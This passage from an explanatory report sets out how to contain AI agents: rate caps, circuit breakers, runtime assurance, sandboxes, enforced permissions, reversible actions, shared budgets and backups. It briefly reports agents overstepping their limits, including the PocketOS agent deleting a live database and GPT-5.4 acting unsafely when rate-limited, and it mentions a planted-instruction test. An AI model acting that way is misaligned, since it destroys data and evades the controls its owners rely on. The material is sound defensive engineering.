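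The records also lack a comparison with people, who delete databases too. Using an agent that destroys live data once in 100,000 tasks would reduce such accidents if engineers do so once in 10,000 tasks, but increase them if engineers do so once in a million. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder, but its published reply contains no figures. Researchers could start to fill this gap by giving engineers the same rebuilt accidents, with the same hazards and instructions, and counting how many run the tests on the live database.

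## Limiting the damage

Some faults in an AI agent will get past even careful analysis and testing, so engineers also limit how much harm a fault can do. A system's damage potential is how much harm it can do before it stops. According to Scharre, this depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the system acts, how long people take to correct it, how far it can reach and how much ammunition it carries.

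### Four weapons with the same fault

Scharre compares four weapons that attack enemy radars. Two of them exist. The HARM is a fast missile, and the Harpy circles over an area until it finds a radar and then crashes into it. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire missiles and fly home. Suppose all four use the same targeting software, and it starts to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones.

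| Weapon | How long it can search | Who chooses the target | Wrong targets it could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About four and a half minutes, over a small area | A person, before each launch | One |
| Harpy | More than two and a half hours, over a wide area | The weapon | One |
| Drone that needs approval | Hours, over a wide area | The drone proposes a target and a person approves it | One, if the person then refuses the rest |
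| Drone that needs no approval | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours, over thousands of miles | The drone | One for each missile it carries |

The HARM and the Harpy can each destroy only one target, but the Harpy is more likely to hit the wrong target because it has much longer to come across one. An operator who sees the first weapon go astray can stop launching more of either kind, but may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air. Even if two drones are identical aircraft, the one whose controller must approve each strike is less dangerous, because the controller can refuse every strike after the first mistake.

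Copies of a weapon share its faults, so Scharre also adds up the damage potential of all the weapons of one type in use. If an air force has 20 drones in the air with six missiles each, a shared fault could make them hit 120 wrong targets when no human has to approve each strike. With human approval, they could hit 20, if every controller allows one bad strike before the warning spreads.

This comparison assumes that controllers notice the first mistake. Scharre accepts that they may not, and says that the steering wheel in a self-driving car gives an inattentive driver only the "illusion of control" at motorway speed.

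For an AI agent, reach means the systems it can log in to, and endurance means how long its access lasts. Unlike a weapon with a fixed load of missiles, an agent can keep sending delete commands for as long as it runs, unless its owner sets a limit.

### Slowing the harm

Suppose an agent starts deleting the wrong customer records at 100 a second, and someone notices and stops it after five minutes. By then the agent has deleted 30,000 records (100 × 300 seconds). If the database limits the agent to 50 deletions a minute, the loss is 250 records (50 × 5).

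The cap gives people more time, but someone still has to notice the deletions. If nobody does for 48 hours, the capped agent deletes 144,000 records, nearly five times as many as the uncapped agent did in five minutes. The cap also has to apply to records rather than requests, since one request can delete a whole table.

Telling an agent about a limit is much less effective than enforcing it. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) had a small open-weight model repair faulty programs under a budget for how much text it could process. Compared with having no budget, the model processed 8 per cent less text when they stated the budget without enforcing it, and 94 per cent less when they enforced it without stating it.

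Enforcing the budget also cut the share of programs the model repaired from 73.5 to 53.5 per cent, because the budget allowed only about two attempts. On a smaller set of tasks, the model succeeded 63 per cent of the time with a budget for one attempt and 82 per cent with a budget for four, so a looser limit recovers much of the lost success. More capable models may follow a stated budget better than this one did.

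A spending limit has to act before the agent spends the money. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents exceeding their budgets, tested software that estimates the cost of each request and refuses any that the budget cannot cover. With a rough estimate, the software set aside too little money for requests that included descriptions of the agent's tools. With a more careful estimate, based on the full text of the request, it blocked the excess spending in advance.

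An agent that reaches a limit may also look for another way to finish its job. *RATION* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 18 tasks in which a service blocked the agent for sending requests too often. In 11 per cent of runs, the agent did something unsafe while looking for alternatives. Rate limits therefore work best alongside narrow permissions, which leave the agent fewer dangerous options.

### Stopping sooner

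A circuit breaker automatically halts activity when a measurement passes a set limit, so nobody has to notice or understand the problem first. In the example, a breaker that trips at 100 deletions in a minute would stop the agent after one second, with 100 records lost. This loss is smaller than under the cap, but a tripped breaker also stops all the agent's useful work until someone resets it.

The breaker's limit has to be higher than the agent's activity in its busiest normal minute. If the agent sometimes has good reason to delete 80 records in a minute, a limit of 60 will keep interrupting it, and staff will be tempted to switch the breaker off. But a limit of 100 lets a faulty agent delete 90 records a minute, or 5,400 an hour, without tripping the breaker.

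Some triggers do not depend on speed. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud systems, the breaker trips when an agent repeatedly fails to repair the same thing, keeps requesting forbidden actions, or makes a change that does not improve the reading that prompted it. A person then takes over the incident. This addresses Hochstein's worry that agents will keep attempting repairs that make things worse.

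An aircraft in flight always needs something to steer it, so halting its controller is not enough. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design in the 1990s. In this design, a complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks whether the system is about to leave a range known to be safe. If it is, a simpler, thoroughly analysed controller takes over. Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example, since its flight computers can fall back on control rules based on those of the older 747. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance.

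The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still rescue the situation. Suppose an AI model steers a delivery robot, and the simple controller does nothing except brake. If the robot moves at speed v, brakes at rate a, and has a monitor that checks for obstacles every t seconds, it needs a clear distance of

v·t + v²/(2a)

If the monitor checks every half second and the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 3 metres to stop from 2 metres a second and 10 metres to stop from 4 metres a second. As long as the monitor enforces this distance and the obstacle stays still, the robot will not hit it, however badly the AI model steers. Engineers only have to show that the monitor and the brakes work, which is far easier than showing that the model is safe.

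The best evidence for this approach comes from aviation. Many F-16 fighters have a system that takes over and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the US Air Force credits it with saving several pilots, including some who had passed out. But an automatic takeover can be dangerous when the system acts on wrong information, as the flight-control system MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

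Runtime assurance suits some office agents better than others. If an agent adjusts the number of servers a company runs, the fallback could be a fixed number that was enough last week. A safe range is much harder to define for an agent that writes to customers, because no instrument measures whether an email is misleading.

### Restricting what an agent can reach

Narrow permissions and isolation limit the total harm even if nobody notices the fault. An agent without permission to delete records will delete none of the 30,000, however fast it works.

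*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nested layers of containment. The innermost is a sandbox, a closed-off workspace in which the agent's programs run. The outer layers limit files, network access, the rate of requests and total spending, so if an action gets past one layer, the next may still stop it. Containment can also make an agent more convenient. OpenAI's Codex, for example, can work without asking users for approval because its sandbox limits the damage it can do.

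A limit works better if it covers everything the agent causes to happen. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ActPlane* that a check on the agent's commands can miss what happens inside the programs those commands start. Their system enforces rules in the computer's operating system, which handles every file and network connection. It slowed agents' ordinary work by 1.9 per cent. In a test of 361 personal assistant tasks, it prevented 74 per cent of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it.

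Somebody also has to turn the owner's wishes into rules that a computer can enforce. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to AI agents and found that 83 per cent of the rules concerned something a computer could observe, such as a command or the contents of a file. But nearly three-quarters of these needed further information about the project or the task. For example, to enforce a rule that the agent must run all the tests before saving a change, a computer would need to know which tests those are.

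ActPlane lets the agent fill in such details, because the agent has usually read the project's files. An agent that misunderstands the project may write a useless rule, but it cannot weaken the rules its owner set before it started.

### Making harm reversible

The damage formula measures harm as it happens, without accounting for whether anyone can undo it. Losing 30,000 records does far less harm if the company can restore them in ten minutes than if it cannot restore them at all.

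With delayed deletion, data disappears from view immediately but stays in storage for a set time. Since the PocketOS accident, Railway's 48-hour delay also covers backups, as Abdelwahab explains. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes an office's files on Friday afternoon and the staff come back on Monday morning, the 48 hours have already passed.

Rollback returns a whole system to an earlier state, so it also removes the good changes made since then. If a company takes 40 bookings an hour and its last saved copy is six hours old, rolling back loses 240 genuine bookings unless another record of them exists. Rollback also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email to a customer or making a payment, and recovering the payment may depend on the recipient's goodwill.

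A system that asks for approval only before acts that are hard to undo needs a way to recognise them. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* gives each proposed repair a score:

score = 1 − (B/B_max) × (1 − r)

Here B is how much of the system the repair could disrupt, B_max is the highest B among the repairs under consideration, and r is how easily people can reverse that type of repair, from 0 to 1. For example, r is 0.9 for restoring an old configuration and 0.1 for restarting a service. The software carries out repairs with a high enough score and refers the rest to a person. A restart scores 0.1 if it is the most disruptive repair under consideration, and 0.91 if it could disrupt a tenth as much as the most disruptive one.

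The score compares each repair only with the others on the list, so a restart that would disrupt 1,000 customers looks safe next to one that would disrupt 10,000. The score also relies on values of r that come from only 30 past repairs.

An approval should cover only what the person saw. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, each approval applies to one exact command and expires, so an agent cannot reuse it for something else. Agents in that design may read anything they have access to without asking, but they need approval to change live systems. They cannot delete anything on those systems, even with approval.

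### Enforced limits compared with written rules

Written rules did not stop the PocketOS agent, and several experiments in 2026 tested what enforcement adds to such rules.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested agents on a simulated airline help desk. A written policy covered, among other things, which bookings the agent could cancel, but its tools did not block forbidden cancellations. In 78 per cent of an older model's failures, the booking records ended up wrong and no tool reported an error.

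The researchers then added four automatic checks that compared each proposed change with the booking records and blocked it if it broke the policy. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and the gain was nearly the same in a repeat with three times as many runs. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, though nobody has repeated that test.

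The checks varied widely in quality. One was right all 161 times it blocked an action and accounted for almost all of the gain. Another was right only 5 per cent of the time. The checks also added little in a simulated shop whose tools already rejected forbidden orders.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a one-page file of written rules on commercial coding agents, some of which worked behind a gate that blocked forbidden requests. Agents behind the gate tried something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rules and twice with them, and the gate stopped every attempt. When agents had no gate and an irrelevant file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the simulated service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service itself refused three of them.

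Because of a mistake in the script that ran the experiment, the agents with written rules nearly always had the gate as well. The study therefore shows that the gate worked but not how well the rules would have worked alone. It also found that written rules can make agents do worse at their tasks. One rule conflicted with the tasks' requirements. Codex followed it, and its score on the tests of its work fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent.

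Enforcement through automatic checks had no significant effect in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), although that study used the same family of simulated help desks as Reddy and colleagues. A check helps only when an agent attempts something forbidden that nothing else would stop, so its value depends on how often that happens.

### Circuit breakers in stock markets

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since the crash of 1987, and economists still disagree about whether they calm trading. One worry is the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so trigger it sooner.

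*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compared a model market that had a circuit breaker with one that did not. In the market with the breaker, prices swung more sharply and trading surged as prices neared the limit, which made a halt more likely. Data from real markets supported these predictions.

Circuit breakers stopped US share trading for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that traders traded less aggressively just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect, and that prices steadied afterwards. WFE represents the exchanges that operate these breakers, so it has an interest in the result.

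*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more mixed results for the same four halts. Prices were more volatile straight after trading resumed, but investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The exchanges also reopened at noticeably different times. Four halts in one month are too few to establish whether circuit breakers calm markets or panic them.

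China had a worse experience with the breaker it introduced in January 2016, which paused trading when prices fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The market closed early on 4 and 7 January, and regulators then suspended the breaker. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that it failed to steady the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. The narrow gap between the two limits probably made things worse, because traders returning from the pause knew another small fall would lock them in overnight. In the United States, the first two limits are 7 and 13 per cent.

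Two safeguards can also strengthen each other's side effects. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that reached their own daily price limits during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull towards those limits, known as the magnet effect, was six times as strong when the whole market was close to a halt. Exchanges might weaken this effect by halting trading in response to volatility instead of the price level, according to calculations in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*.

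The magnet effect depends on traders losing money if they act too late. An agent that tidies a database has no such reason to hurry as it nears a limit, but agents competing for something scarce might have one, like those that sent 2.4 million requests for a few places in a queue.

### When stopping is dangerous

A circuit breaker works only if the system has a safe state, in which it does no further harm. The nuclear core at Three Mile Island went on heating after the chain reaction stopped, and Waymo's stationary cars blocked fire crews during the San Francisco blackout. Knight Capital would still have held shares it did not want even if a circuit breaker had worked perfectly.

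Office work can be unsafe to interrupt too. If a breaker halts an agent after it has paid 600 of a company's 1,000 staff, a restart may pay people twice, as it may when a connection drops during a refund. A designer can have the agent record each payment and also let the breaker act only between payments. Databases offer a similar protection, called a transaction, which makes a group of changes either all take effect or all fail.

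Designers also have to decide what happens when a safeguard breaks. In a power cut, the electric lock on a fire exit should open and the one on a bank vault should stay shut. The airline checks by Reddy and colleagues let an action through if they crashed, so that a faulty check would not block good work. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a crashed check blocks the action. Blocking is sensible for a deletion, which can usually wait, but wrong when an agent has to close a gas valve.

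### Limits that a group exceeds

A group of agents can do too much damage even if each one stays within its own limit, as happened in *EAIR* when the customer service agents' separate payments added up to more than the company allowed. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates the problem on a larger scale. Its imaginary company has 50 purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000, and can tolerate $250,000 of possible losses a day. Then news of a price rise makes buying look sensible to all the agents at once.

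Every order was within its agent's limit, but the total exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit. With ten agents the company stayed within its limit, and with 1,000 the total reached 48 times the limit. Adding agents can therefore make a company unsafe even if nobody changes any agent's permissions.

A circuit breaker that halted all 50 agents when losses reached the limit worked well if it received loss data instantly, keeping total losses to 1.03 times the limit. If the data was delayed by as long as the buying rush lasted, losses reached 2.2 times the limit, barely better than with no breaker.

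A shared budget did much better. Before each order, the software set aside enough of the company's budget to cover the likely loss, and refused the order if too little was left. This kept every run within the limit, as long as the loss estimates were right. But when the rush also reduced how much the company could recover from its orders, losses exceeded the limit in 59 per cent of runs, even though the budget still appeared to have room.

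The budget allowed only 14 per cent of the orders in the rush. Once it was used up, ordinary purchases also had to wait until it renewed. Doubling the budget let more orders through, but the company then exceeded its limit in a third of runs.

The agents in this simulation follow simple invented rules, but real agents do respond alike. In records from a security test where different agents encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84 per cent took the same action.

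Agents can also create helpers. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), whatever a parent has already used counts toward its helper's limit, so if the parent has used 60 of its 100 units, the helper can use at most 40. This works for a single chain, but if a parent starts two helpers side by side, they have to share one running total, because otherwise each could use the full 40.

A shared budget also needs someone with authority over all the agents. If the 50 purchasing agents belonged to 50 companies, they could still buy up a supplier's entire stock even if each kept to its own budget. A marketplace could set a common limit in its rules, but Reid and colleagues point out that agents that meet on the open internet have no central authority.

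### Backups that share a fault

A backup protects data only if it survives whatever destroys the original, as Railway's copies at another site did in the PocketOS case. Keeping a copy at another site is not enough if one password gives access to both sites, because an agent that finds the password can delete both copies.

A continuously updated second copy of the data helps when a disk breaks, but it also copies mistakes. If an agent deletes 30,000 records, the second copy loses them within moments. Copies saved on earlier dates solve this if they go back far enough. Suppose a company keeps one copy from each of the last seven nights, and an agent starts entering wrong prices. If nobody notices for ten days, all seven copies contain wrong prices.

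People also need to practise restoring data from backups. A company that has never tried may find that its backup is incomplete, or that restoring it takes three days when customers can wait only three hours.

### What safeguards cost, and who pays

Most safeguards make an agent less useful. The cap of 50 deletions a minute saves 29,750 records in the accident, but it makes a legitimate clean-up of 30,000 old records take ten hours instead of five minutes.

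*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how restrictions affected 12 coding agents on 89 tasks. Under the strictest rules, the agents could contact only approved internet addresses, could change files only in a small workspace, and could not act as an administrator. Their success rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 per cent.

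Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible under these rules, but that can explain at most about 8 points of any agent's loss. Agents also wasted time on blocked actions or finished with wrong answers. They learned about the restrictions only from error messages, so explaining them clearly might reduce the loss.

Under the restrictions, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least but its cost rose the most, while GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose the least but its success rate fell by 18 points. A company that chooses an agent by its unrestricted score may therefore pick the wrong one for a restricted system.

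*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for circuit breakers, which keep a service available to everyone by abandoning some users' tasks. It lists coordinating limits across agents, tools and tasks as an unsolved problem, because rigid limits can stop agents from doing useful work.

Safeguards often protect people other than those who have to set them up. A developer who takes the time to create a narrow access token gets no benefit from it when nothing goes wrong. If the developer uses a broad token and an agent misuses it, much of the harm falls on others, such as the rental firms and their customers in the PocketOS case. Left to themselves, developers will therefore tend to choose too little protection, so providers have good reason to make the narrow token the default.

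Delayed deletion has the opposite problem. In a Railway forum thread, *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer had deleted a service and wanted to install it again. The old volume still counted towards the customer's storage allowance, and customers had no way to end the 48-hour wait themselves. The safeguard was meant for accidental deletions, so it didn't help this customer. Railway could stop counting deleted volumes towards the allowance, but it would then have to pay for two days of extra storage.
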